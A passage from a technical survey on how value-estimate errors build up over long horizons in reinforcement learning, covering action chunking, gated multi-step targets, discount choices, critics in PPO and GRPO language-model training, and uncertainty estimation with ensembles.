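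The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that residuals average zero, leaves out the random variation in long returns, and treats the task as deterministic. In practice, L may also change with n.

### Treating several actions as one decision

A critic can avoid the bias by rating whole sequences of actions. An *action chunk* is a fixed sequence of h actions that the agent carries out without looking at the results until the end. The critic learns in three steps:

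1. It takes a recorded state and the h actions that followed it.
2. It adds up the h recorded rewards and adds γ^h times its estimate for the next state and the next chunk.
3. It moves its estimate for the whole recorded chunk toward this target.

A poor second action no longer lowers the value of a good first action, because the critic rates the pair together. If no residual exceeds C, the largest value error E satisfies E ≤ C + γ^h E, so

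$$E \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma^h}$$

With γ = 0.99, the multiplier falls from 100 for single actions to about 20 for chunks of five and 4.5 for chunks of 25.

The drawback is that the agent can't react within a chunk. Suppose a robot drives up to two doors, and a coin toss decides which one opens as it arrives. If the robot looks before choosing, it always gets through and gets a reward of 1. A fixed plan such as "drive, then left" works half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5.

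The log can also make such plans look better than they are. If the logged robot always looked before choosing a door, "drive, then left" appears only in runs where the left door opened. A chunk critic would then value the plan at 1, although following it blindly earns 0.5. Chunked targets are therefore unbiased only if the recorded actions within a chunk didn't depend on chance events missing from the critic's input at the start of the chunk.

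*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) keeps a policy that reacts at every step. It trains a chunk critic separately, then trains an ordinary one-step critic with an added penalty for deviating from the chunk critic's estimates. The table gives average success rates in percent on simulated robot tasks. Some baseline figures come from earlier papers.

| Method | Moving objects | Walking through mazes |
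|---|---|---|
| One-step targets | 38 | 49 |
| n-step returns | 35 | 24 |
| Action chunks | 57 | 8 |
| One-step critic with chunk guidance | 76 | 35 |

Chunks helped a robot arm but hurt walking robots, which need to correct their balance constantly. Song and colleagues suspect that the chunked policies learned poorly in the mazes and that the resulting chunk critic then misled the one-step critic. The results also depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, which the team doesn't have a way to set for a new task.

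Adding subgoals shortens the chain further. Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, assumes that each backup adds an error of at most ε, however many steps it covers. A task of T steps then has an error of at most Tε with one-step targets and (T/k)ε with chunks of k actions. If one critic plans subgoals c steps apart and another plans chunks between them, the bound is

$$\frac{T}{c}\,\varepsilon + \frac{c}{k}\,\varepsilon$$

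The best spacing is c = √(Tk), which gives a bound of 2ε√(T/k). For 4,000 steps and chunks of five, the bound falls from 4,000ε to 800ε with chunks alone, and to about 57ε with chunks and the best spacing together.

Jawaid offers this as intuition rather than a guarantee. The sum counts the chunk critic's error only once, although the robot relies on that critic in each of about 28 segments. If every segment loses the full amount of the error, the total loss is again about 800ε.

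### Penalizing estimates that contradict a recorded run

Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and use longer stretches of the log only as a check. Following recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally can't be better, on average, than acting optimally from the start. If R is the discounted sum of k recorded rewards starting from step i, two inequalities follow:

$$Q^*(s_i,a_i) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma^k \max_a Q^*(s_{i+k},a)\big]$$

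$$\max_a Q^*(s_i,a) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma^k Q^*(s_{i+k},a_{i+k})\big]$$

Their method, long-horizon Q-learning, applies them as follows:

1. It draws a stretch of a recorded run and computes the usual one-step loss at every step.
2. It compares pairs of steps in the stretch, using estimates it has already computed.
3. If an early action's estimate is lower than the first inequality allows, a penalty pushes it up.
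4. If a later action's estimate is higher than the second allows, a penalty pushes it down.
5. If neither inequality fails, the pair adds no penalty.

In the run that backed up from cell 6, the three-step return was −7 and the correct value was −5. An estimate of −5 satisfies the first inequality, so the mistake has no effect. An estimate of −12 would violate the inequality, so it would rise.

The check misses some important errors. The earlier critic that added 50 to every value in a log with no move from cell 9 satisfies both inequalities for every pair of steps in the log, because the extra 50 appears on both sides. An overestimate that grows toward the start of a run also passes, because much better actions could have been available. The second inequality can still catch an inflated estimate late in a run before ordinary updates carry it back to earlier steps.

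With stretches of 64 steps, the method succeeded in 76% of trials in the large humanoid maze, about twice the best result for n-step returns. Success ranged from 31% on one goal to 99% on another. Its average value estimates stayed within the possible range, unlike those of one-step learning. Across five other groups of tasks with the same type of policy, the method averaged 71%, compared with 55% for eight-step returns and 49% for one-step targets. It needed no extra network evaluations and slowed training by about 5% on average.

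The argument is weaker when outcomes are random, because the inequalities hold on average but not in every run. In the slippery corridor, about 13% of forward runs from cell 1 reach the dock without slipping and return −9. The true value is −11.25, so the penalty would push a correct estimate up after these lucky runs, without pushing it back down after unlucky ones.

Abraham and colleagues prove that the average false penalty stays below a limit however long the stretch is. For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, that limit is about 800 million, which is too large to be a useful measure of accuracy. But in experiments where they added random noise to the robots' movements and recorded new data at each noise level, the method always did at least as well as one-step learning.

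### Choosing which recorded actions to follow

Instead of using the same n everywhere, Xu and colleagues decide at each recorded action whether to extend the target through it. Their horizon-scalable Q-learning works in four steps:

1. A network that imitates the log proposes N actions at each recorded state.
2. The critic rates the recorded action and the proposals. A gate c is 1 if the recorded action scores at least as high as every proposal, and 0 otherwise.
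3. Starting from the end of a recorded segment, the method computes each target from the one after it.
4. The critic trains on the targets at every position in the segment.

The formula in the third step is

$$Y_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, c_{t+1}\big[\,Y_{t+1} - Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\big]$$

The first two terms are the one-step target. The last term adds what the later part of the run reveals beyond the critic's current estimate, but only if the gate is open.

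Suppose all estimates in the ten-cell corridor are zero and a run goes straight from cell 7 to the dock. Every action ties, so the gates are open and the targets for cells 9, 8 and 7 are −1, −2 and −3. All three are correct after one pass, whereas one-step targets would all be −1. Now suppose the run had stepped back from cell 8. Once the critic's estimate for going forward from cell 8 is higher than its estimate for going back, the gate closes at the backward step, and that mistake no longer affects the target for reaching cell 8.

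Older corrections, such as Retrace, compare how likely the new policy and the logged policy are to take each recorded action. Many current robot policies can generate actions, but the probabilities of those actions are hard to compute. Xu and colleagues show that their gate is the limiting case of such a correction for a policy heavily weighted toward the critic's highest-rated actions among those the log supports. The gate therefore works without these probabilities, using only the critic's ranking of actions.

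When the log contained mistakes, the new method had a lower error at every length of the combination lock than either one-step or 64-step targets. Even a few mistakes made the 64-step critic very inaccurate, because a single mistake near the end of the longest lock wastes thousands of steps.

Xu and colleagues then tested six groups of simulated robot tasks, with 16-step segments and N = 4. Each method trained for a million updates on a log, then a million more while it collected new experience. Eight-step returns were the best of the ordinary TD methods, with a success rate of 49% against 74% for the new method. On a task with three cubes, the new method succeeded 54% of the time and neither type of longer return succeeded at all. The version with the same 16-step segments but no gate did worst on average. The table shows how much of the success came before the methods collected new experience.

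| Method | Success after the log alone (%) | After new experience (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gated targets with action chunks | 41 | 81 |
| Gated targets | 40 | 74 |
| Inequality penalties | 34 | 62 |
| Action chunks | 21 | 45 |

The gains are therefore much smaller for a system that must learn from a fixed log. The amount of data also matters. The inequality penalties reached only 26% in the large humanoid maze here, with a log of four million transitions and segments far shorter than 64 steps, whereas Abraham and colleagues had used 100 million transitions.

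The method left 77% of targets at one step, extended 17% to two, and extended only 6% further. Xu and colleagues conclude that it succeeds by choosing which targets to extend, not by extending them far. But the choice of N would produce similar shares by itself. Because the proposals imitate the logged actions, a typical logged action has about a one-in-five chance of beating four of them, which would leave about 80% of targets at one step and 16% at two.

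Targets that average about 1.3 steps shorten the chain of backups by only about a quarter. Under the square-root law, this would reduce the accumulated error by roughly 13%. The chain may be even shorter along good routes, where the gate opens more often, but the reduction in backups probably doesn't explain the whole gain over one-step learning.

The gate also depends on the estimates it is meant to improve. If the critic overrates a poor recorded action, the gate stays open and the target follows that action. If it overrates a proposal, the gate closes and the target uses the overrated estimate instead. Xu and colleagues list this reliance on the critic's ranking as a limitation.

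A version with 25-action chunks succeeded in 82% of trials on eight longer tasks of up to 5,000 steps, compared with 53% for 100-step returns and 46% for 200-step returns. These figures come from a single training run per task.

### Building long values from short ones

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, change the shape of the chain. Their method, DCRL, learns how many steps separate any state from any goal. If a recorded run goes from s to g through w, its length is the sum of its two parts:

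$$d(s,g) = d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

The method uses this relation in four steps:

1. It picks a stretch of a recorded run and splits it in the middle.
2. It keeps splitting each half until only single moves remain, whose length is known.
3. It trains the critic on the shortest pieces first, then on the pieces that combine them, and finally on the whole stretch.
4. A second loss uses n-step targets for goals from anywhere in the log, so that the critic can find shorter routes by joining different runs.

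For 2,048 steps, ordinary 64-step targets form a chain of 31 backups, while the halving method needs only five levels to reach pieces of 64 steps. Accurate information therefore reaches the longest distances after five rounds of learning instead of 31, but the worst-case error doesn't improve. Each combined estimate contains the errors of its two halves plus a new error of at most ε, so the bound after five levels is (2⁵ − 1)ε = 31ε, the same as for the chain.

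The order of training seems to matter more than where the split falls. In a large humanoid maze, the method succeeded 93% of the time with the normal order and 18% when it trained on long pieces first. Splitting at random points instead of in the middle gave 92%.

A combination-lock experiment showed the same effect only over long distances. With 1,024 states, Jeon and Lee measured an average long-range error of 1.8 steps for the ordered version and 1.6 for a version that trained on the pieces in random order. With 2,048 states, the random-order version's error rose to 9.1 steps, about the same as with ordinary 64-step targets, while the ordered version's error barely changed.

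On five of the hardest simulated robot tasks, the method averaged 64%, compared with 55% for SHARSA and 49% for n-step returns. It did best in the maze and on two button puzzles. SHARSA did much better on the cube tasks, scoring 74% against 37% with four cubes and 15% against 5% with eight. The cube tasks are shorter than the maze, so their difficulty must come partly from something other than length.

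DCRL assumes that actions have predictable results. When results depend on chance, two runs between the same states may differ in route and length, and the rule for combining halves generally fails. The second loss also favors the shortest recorded routes, so it could overvalue a route that was short only by luck.

### Lowering the discount factor

An engineer can also shorten the horizon by lowering the discount factor, γ. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the limit on accumulated error, C/(1−γ), from 100C to 10C. But it also changes which value the critic estimates, while the other methods try to estimate the same value more accurately.

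This can be a good trade when data are scarce. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, split the resulting loss into two parts. One comes from errors in a learned model of the environment, and a shorter horizon can reduce it. The other comes from planning too little ahead, and would remain even with a perfect model. If γ* is the discount factor above which the best policy stops changing, this second part is at most

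$$\kappa\;\frac{\gamma^*-\gamma}{1-\gamma^*}\;\frac{d}{1-\gamma^*(1-d)}$$

Here κ is the largest difference in value between two states, measured with the lower discount factor. The number d, between 0 and 1, measures how much the short-sighted choice can change the probabilities of what happens next. With γ* = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 9κ if d = 1 but about 0.8κ if d = 0.001. A short horizon is therefore fairly safe when actions barely affect the future. It offers little protection when one action can lead to a much worse state, as is typical of serious accidents.

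Lefebvre and Durand also argue that a short horizon may suit an agent that observes only part of its surroundings, because the situations it can tell apart may differ less in value. But those values may look similar only because the agent can't distinguish a dangerous state from several harmless ones.

A harm k steps away counts for γ^k of its full size:

| Discount factor | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
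|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With discount factor γ, an immediate gain of 1 outweighs a later harm of size M once the delay exceeds ln M / ln(1/γ) steps. For a harm of 1,000, this is about 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and 687 at γ = 0.99. Raising the harm to 1,000,000 only doubles these delays. Small rewards along the way shorten the delay needed. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step outweighs a final harm of 1,000 after about 239 steps, even though the rewards total only 239 before discounting.

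The first harms to drop out of the value estimates are those that an early decision makes unavoidable but that arrive late and all at once, such as a part that fails after months of rough use. Even the estimates of a critic with no value error would leave them out. A harm that begins soon and continues is still counted, at least in part.

### What short segments can hide

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives three small tasks in which a program that learns only from segments of H steps can't reliably find the best policy, no matter how much data it has.

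In the first task, the agent chooses left or right and then passes through a long row of states with no further choices. Going left earns a reward of 1 at the end, and going right earns nothing. If every training segment starts after the choice and stops before the end, the segments look the same for both actions, so the agent can't learn which action was better from any number of them.

The second task offers a greedy and a patient action at each of H + 1 steps. The greedy action earns 1 and the patient action earns nothing, but taking the greedy action even once triggers a penalty of M at the end. With H = 10 and M = 1,000, a policy that is always greedy appears to earn 11 if the program stops counting before the penalty. Its full return is −989, while the patient policy earns zero.

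The third task has two branches that end in different rewards. The program's description of the states makes the branches look identical until the last step, which no segment includes. This description causes part of the problem, and longer segments would help only if they showed how each branch ends and which first action led to it.

These examples don't rule out n-step returns in general, because an n-step target ends with an estimate of all later rewards. In the second task, a critic whose input includes whether the agent has ever been greedy could learn the penalty from the last segment and pass it back through earlier ones. A program that drops the final estimate would avoid bootstrapping errors but would never learn the penalty.

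In the paper, a problem is *H-sufficient* if policies with different full returns always produce different segments. A program can't confirm this condition from the segments alone. If the penalty in the second task were zero, every segment that ends before that point would be unchanged, but the greedy policy would be best.

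## Do value functions in language-model training suffer from it?

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats each token as an action, so an answer of 8,000 tokens is a task of 8,000 steps, often with a reward only at the end. If a critic learned its values by passing them back through thousands of estimates, small residuals could add up to a large error. Most current methods avoid this by training the critic on full returns or by using no critic. Critics trained on full returns still make large errors, but for other reasons.

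### What the critic does

The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, and each action adds one token to the end. A program typically checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Engineers usually leave out discounting, so the true value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method, trains two networks. The actor is the language model itself, and the critic is usually a second copy of it that outputs a value at each token. PPO makes a token more likely if its estimated advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It estimates the advantage from the TD errors δ of that token and all later ones:

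$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k\ge 0} \lambda^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage equals the λ-return minus the critic's estimate for the current state, V(s_t). With λ = 1, it reduces to the final reward minus V(s_t). An error in V(s_t) then makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them, because V(s_t) doesn't depend on which token the model chooses next. With a smaller λ, the advantage also includes errors from later estimates.

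*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce noise. The critic evaluates the current model on the model's own recent answers, and the critic's target contains no maximum over tokens. Maximization bias and missing actions are therefore much less of a concern here.

### Why PPO failed on long answers

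The usual PPO settings relied on a long chain of estimates. They used λ = 0.95 for both the actor's advantages and the critic's targets, which gives an average return length of 20 tokens. In an answer of 8,000 tokens, value then passes through about 400 estimates. With typical residuals of 0.01, the error at the start of the answer would be about 0.2 if the residuals were uncorrelated and 4 if they all had the same sign, even though the true value is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

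Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that PPO with these settings failed on math problems that need long reasoning. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They identified two causes.

The first was the critic's starting point, which is often a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. It tends to give unfinished answers lower scores, so its estimates rise as an answer gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same. Suppose they rise by 0.001 per token. Every TD error is then 0.001 too high, and an early token's advantage is too high by about 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. Tokens near the end have fewer later TD errors to add, so their bias is smaller. Training therefore favors early tokens, and the answers get shorter. The errors add up along the answer, but they come from the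 critic's initial weights, not from repeated backups.

The second cause was that the final reward's weight shrinks with distance from the end of the answer. At a token 100 steps before the end, the weight is only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Further rounds of training can carry the value back, but at roughly 20 tokens per round, reaching the start of an 8,000-token answer would take about 400 rounds. Until then, the critic's estimates for early tokens mostly reflect how it was initialized. This is slow learning, as in the longest combination locks, and it would occur even if no new errors accumulated.

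Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a fixed model. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets throughout, while the actor can keep a lower λ. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 32-billion-parameter model scored 41.9% with VC-PPO, compared with 5.6% with plain PPO.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added further changes, including a λ for the actor that depends on the answer's length l:

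$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With α set to 0.05, the average return length is always one-twentieth of the answer's length. The table shows the results of removing some of the changes one at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
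| Full VAPO | 60 |

Leaving out pretraining lowered the score most, even though the critic still learned from full returns. Going back to a shared λ for the critic and the policy lowered it by 27 points. Yue and colleagues say that bootstrapping accumulates errors over long answers, but we can't tell from the test scores whether accumulated error or slow propagation of the reward caused the drop.

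Full returns are practical here partly because the reward is a single 0 or 1. Its standard deviation is at most 0.5 however long the answer is, unlike that of a return in the slippery corridor. The model also generates fresh answers during training, so there is less need to learn from old data.

### The errors that remain

A critic trained on full returns has no chain of backups, so any error comes from limited data, incomplete training or poor generalization.

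Using a lower λ for the actor doesn't bring the chain back. If ε is the critic's value error, the resulting error in the advantage, apart from sampling noise, is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge1}\lambda^{k-1}\,\varepsilon(s_{t+k}) \;-\; \varepsilon(s_t)$$

where ε is zero once the answer has ended. The sum is a weighted average of later value errors, so the total can't exceed twice the largest value error, however long the answer. Some bootstrapping of this kind can be worth its bias. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, an actor λ of 0.99 scored 41.9%, compared with 29.4% for λ = 1.

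In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) measured how large the remaining errors are in a PPO critic trained with λ = 1. Because they could restart the language model from any partial answer, which is rarely possible with a physical robot, they generated 256 continuations from each reasoning step. They used the share of correct continuations as the true value, with a standard error of at most about 0.03, and compared it with the critic's estimate.

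When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the critic often rated hopeless partial answers as promising and good ones as poor. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the sampled value started low and rose to only about 65%. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. This test is hard because most reasoning steps barely change the probability of success, but estimates based on a few sampled continuations did well on it.

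The usual training statistics gave little sign of the problem. The critic's *explained variance*, the share of the variation in values that its estimates account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well on this measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't identify which step of an answer was a mistake.

The critic's errors were also larger later in the reasoning. If errors simply accumulated backward, they would be larger early on, because an early estimate includes the residuals of every later step. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps vary more. They didn't test this directly, but it is consistent with the critic failing to generalize.

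The paper's own method replaces the critic with the average result of nine continuations from each step. It matched PPO's best accuracy on the same model in about a third as many updates and two-thirds of the time, although each update took nearly twice as long. The two methods differed only in their value estimates, so the critic's errors must have slowed PPO down.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related failure, in which the critic's value fell when the model noticed a contradiction but not at the earlier mistake that caused it. The paper attributes this to the critic predicting the final result rather than whether each step is correct. But an accurate prediction of the final result would also fall at the mistake, unless the model usually recovered from it. In one of Kazemnejad and colleagues' examples, the model substitutes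 a number into the wrong function, and the probability of success, estimated by sampling, drops by 0.6 at that step. A PPO critic therefore does not reliably detect individual mistakes.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, compared the two kinds of critic target more directly. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should score nearly 100%. With λ = 0.99, the critic matched its targets almost perfectly, but training remained unstable. Because the targets were bootstrapped, a close match was weak evidence that the critic had learned the true values. Switching the critic to full returns made training steadier and faster.

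Limiting the critic's estimates to between 0 and 1 also helped, since the original critic's estimates often fell outside this range. The experiment shows that bootstrapped targets can harm language-model training. It doesn't show how the harm grows with answer length, because Qi and colleagues compared the critic with observed rewards rather than with the true value at each token.

### Training without a critic

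Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the model DeepSeek-R1 made popular, removes the critic. It generates a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here R_i is the reward for answer i, and R̄ and σ_R are the group's mean and standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, every token in those two gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every token in the other six gets about −0.58. GRPO learns no value estimates, so it has no value errors to pass back. It also saves the memory a critic would need, which was 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model in Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests. In Yuan and colleagues' shorter AIME tests, GRPO scored 35.8%, far above plain PPO but below VC-PPO.

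The drawback is that GRPO gives every part of an answer the same credit. If a wrong answer contains 900 tokens of sound reasoning and then one false step, training discourages all of it equally. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, point out that the group average estimates the value of the prompt but is a biased estimate of the value of later states. This leaves more noise in the policy updates but doesn't bias them the way a wrong bootstrapped estimate does. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

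Some newer methods recover part of this information without a critic. *TRCA* (2026) describes one of them, GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same state in different runs. This works only when states recur, which is more likely on a website with a few pages than in free-form reasoning.

### Critics for long agent tasks

An *agent* alternates between writing and using tools, such as a search engine or a command line. A run can take dozens of turns and end in a single pass-or-fail reward. Generating long runs in groups takes a lot of compute, which has renewed interest in critics.

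Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Every PPO critic learned from full returns, and the team varied how much the actor relied on the critic's estimates. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model carried out command-line tasks of up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO led by up to 5.9 points when each update used 128 or 512 attempts, but the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the computation. These command-line results come from one training run per setting.

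Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by asking how closely each method's update points in the ideal direction. For B runs per update, the expected cosine similarity is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where c measures how well the average update points in the right direction and ν measures noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. PPO's updates are then better below 1,500 runs and GRPO's are better above. More runs reduce the noise but can't raise c. In tests on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, heavier reliance on the critic lowered c further as training went on. This bias came from critics that had no chain of backups, so a poor fit alone can make a critic costly.

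Other recent work also points to fitting problems. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, trained a model to fill in Sudoku grids over many turns. An ordinary critic trained on full returns did worse than the group average, but a critic that was given the solved grid did better than both. Without the solution, the critic has to work out much of the puzzle to judge a single move. The critics had only 20 steps of pretraining, so more might have narrowed the gap. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes the problem to critics having to produce a value in one step, and proposes a critic that reasons in writing first. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) suggests that a critic's internal representation and training target may not match how the language model uses earlier text.

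Another idea is to estimate values for whole turns. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined a search agent's critic over 2,048 runs and found that about 90% of the variance in its estimates lay between turns. The runs averaged eight turns each, so bootstrapping once per turn would give a chain of about eight estimates instead of thousands. *VETTA* (2026) trains one critic with separate outputs for turns and tokens. But in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), values for whole steps worked worse than values for tokens.

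Hou and colleagues use one run per task, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest run in a group. They pretrain the critic, train it on full returns and update it twice for every actor update. When they calculate advantages, they skip the text that tools return and connect the end of one action directly to the start of the next. On a software-repair benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% with this method and 27.0% with an improved version of GRPO.

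Critic-free training is still more common in open research. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant baseline for agents, and Wei and colleagues say the open-source community has largely abandoned critics. One large exception is GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, whose agent training used Hou and colleagues' method. Companies with closed models may use different methods.

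Longer tasks could make bootstrapping attractive again. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that value estimates could let a model learn from a long run before it finishes. If the critic also trained on those unfinished runs, it would be bootstrapping, and errors could accumulate.

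## How uncertain is a value estimate, and does pessimism protect against it?

A program usually can't measure its critic's value error, but it can estimate how large the error might be. It can then act on a deliberately low estimate of value, which researchers call *pessimism* or *conservatism*. Both steps are difficult because uncertainty passes back through the same chain of backups as value.

### Chance and ignorance

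In the slippery corridor, the return from cell 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.7. This spread comes from chance, so more data won't reduce it. Researchers call it *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as the data grow.

Suppose a log contains 100 forward moves from each of the nine cells before the dock, and the program estimates each cell's chance of slipping separately. The estimated value of cell 1 has a standard error of about 0.19. With 400 moves per cell, the standard error falls to about 0.09, but single runs vary as much as before.

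Now suppose the log contains 100 moves from cell 1 only, and the program assumes that the whole floor is equally slippery. Any error in the estimated slipperiness repeats in all nine cells, so the standard error is 0.56 even if the assumption is correct. If the floor gets more slippery further on, nothing in the log would show it.

Some methods learn the full distribution of returns instead of the average. They show how bad an unlucky run could be, but not how far the estimated average might be from the true one.

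### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Take a chain of states with no randomness, where the program doesn't know the average reward μ_t at each step. The value is then Q_t = μ_t + γQ_{t+1}. If errors about this reward are independent of errors about later ones, their variances add. Multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ², so

$$\mathrm{Var}[Q_t] = \mathrm{Var}[\mu_t] + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}[Q_{t+1}]$$

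O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, extended this to tasks with random transitions. They treat the unknown rewards and transition probabilities as having a *posterior*, which gives each possible value a probability in light of the data. For a fixed policy in an undiscounted task of H steps, they prove that

$$\mathrm{Var}[Q_h(s,a)] \le \nu_h(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\bar P(s'|s,a)\,\mathrm{Var}[Q_{h+1}(s',a')]$$

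$$\nu_h(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}[\mu(s,a)] + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}[P(s'|s,a)]}{\bar P(s'|s,a)}$$

Here P̄ is the posterior average of the transition probability, Q_max is the largest possible value, and ν is the *local uncertainty*, which depends only on the current state and action. Replacing the inequality with an equality gives the uncertainty Bellman equation, whose solution is an upper bound on the variance of every value. The proof assumes that no state recurs within a run. Including the step number in the state ensures this.

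The limit can be very loose. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, every reward is known and lies between −1 and 1, and each action leads to one of two states with equal probability. After about 100 observations of each action, the sum of the variance ratios is about 0.01. Q_max is 100, so the local uncertainty is 100 at every step. Summed over 100 steps, this gives a variance limit of 10,000 at the start. That is a standard deviation of 100, even though every return lies between −100 and 100. If the two next states always differ in value by only 1, the true standard deviation is about 0.5.

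Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, derived an exact equation for the posterior variance U(s) of a state's value:

$$U(s) = \gamma^2 u(s) + \gamma^2 \sum_{a,s'} \pi(a|s)\,\bar P(s'|s,a)\,U(s')$$

$$u(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi,\bar P}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi,P}\big[V^{P}(s')\big]\Big]$$

V̄ is the posterior average of the value function, and V^P is the value function under transition probabilities P. The first variance in u(s) includes every source of uncertainty about the next state's average value. The second is the part due to chance, averaged over plausible environments. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic part.

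A small example shows how the exact equation differs from an earlier upper bound by Zhou and others, which was tighter than the original. Suppose a state leads to a second state with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.7, and otherwise to one worth nothing. The second state is worth either 40 or 50. If all four combinations are equally likely and there is no discounting, the first state is worth 24, 28, 30 or 35, with a variance of 15.7. The earlier bound gives 21.3. Luis and colleagues report the same two figures for their own example. The earlier bound is too high because it multiplies the variance of the second state's value by the average probability of getting there, 0.65. The correct multiplier is the average of the squared probability, about 0.43. The exact equation corrects for this with a slightly negative local uncertainty.

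The exact equation assumes that no state recurs within a run and that errors about the transitions from one state are independent of errors about those from another. The second assumption is natural for a table with a separate estimate for each state, but a neural network uses the same weights for many states, so its errors are likely to be related across states.

### Errors that variance leaves out

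If every local error is independent and has a standard deviation of σ, the variance settles where U = σ² + γ²U. The typical total error is then

$$\sqrt{U} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

At γ = 0.99, this is 7.1σ. If every local error were +σ instead, the total would be 100σ, and the error bars would be 14 times too narrow. Maximization bias and poor generalization can both produce errors that share a sign. A program could account for them if its posterior allowed for errors shared between states, but the equations above don't allow for shared errors.

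### Critics that disagree

The usual way to estimate a neural critic's uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, a group of critics that start from different random weights. The less the data determine the value, the more the critics' estimates should differ. Subtracting a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation from their average gives a cautious estimate, called a *lower confidence bound*.

The result depends on how the critics get their targets. In the original ten-cell corridor, suppose a log has no move from cell 9, and three critics guess that cell's value as −10, 0 and +10. With independent targets, each critic computes its targets from its own estimates of later cells. Without discounting, the three critics value cell 1 at −18, −8 and +2, so they disagree as much about cell 1 as they do about cell 9.

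With shared targets, all three critics train toward the same number. Their average for cell 9 minus one standard deviation is −8.2, so every critic learns −9.2 for cell 8 and −16.2 for cell 1. The estimates are now pessimistic, but the critics agree perfectly about cell 1 even though its value depends on a guess about cell 9.

With neural networks, shared targets can even turn the intended penalty into a bonus. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, studied extremely wide networks that differ only in their initial weights. Let d_i be the part of critic i's later estimates that comes from its initial weights rather than the data. Let the matrix C describe how training on the recorded state-action pairs changes the estimates for the pairs that follow them. After many backups, the two methods subtract

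$$\text{independent: } \mathrm{SD}_i\big[(I+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots)\,d_i\big] \qquad \text{shared: } (I+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots)\,\mathrm{SD}_i[d_i]$$

where SD_i is the standard deviation across critics, taken separately for each pair. A standard deviation can't be negative, so the independent method never adds a bonus. The shared method takes the standard deviation first and then multiplies it by C, which can contain negative numbers.

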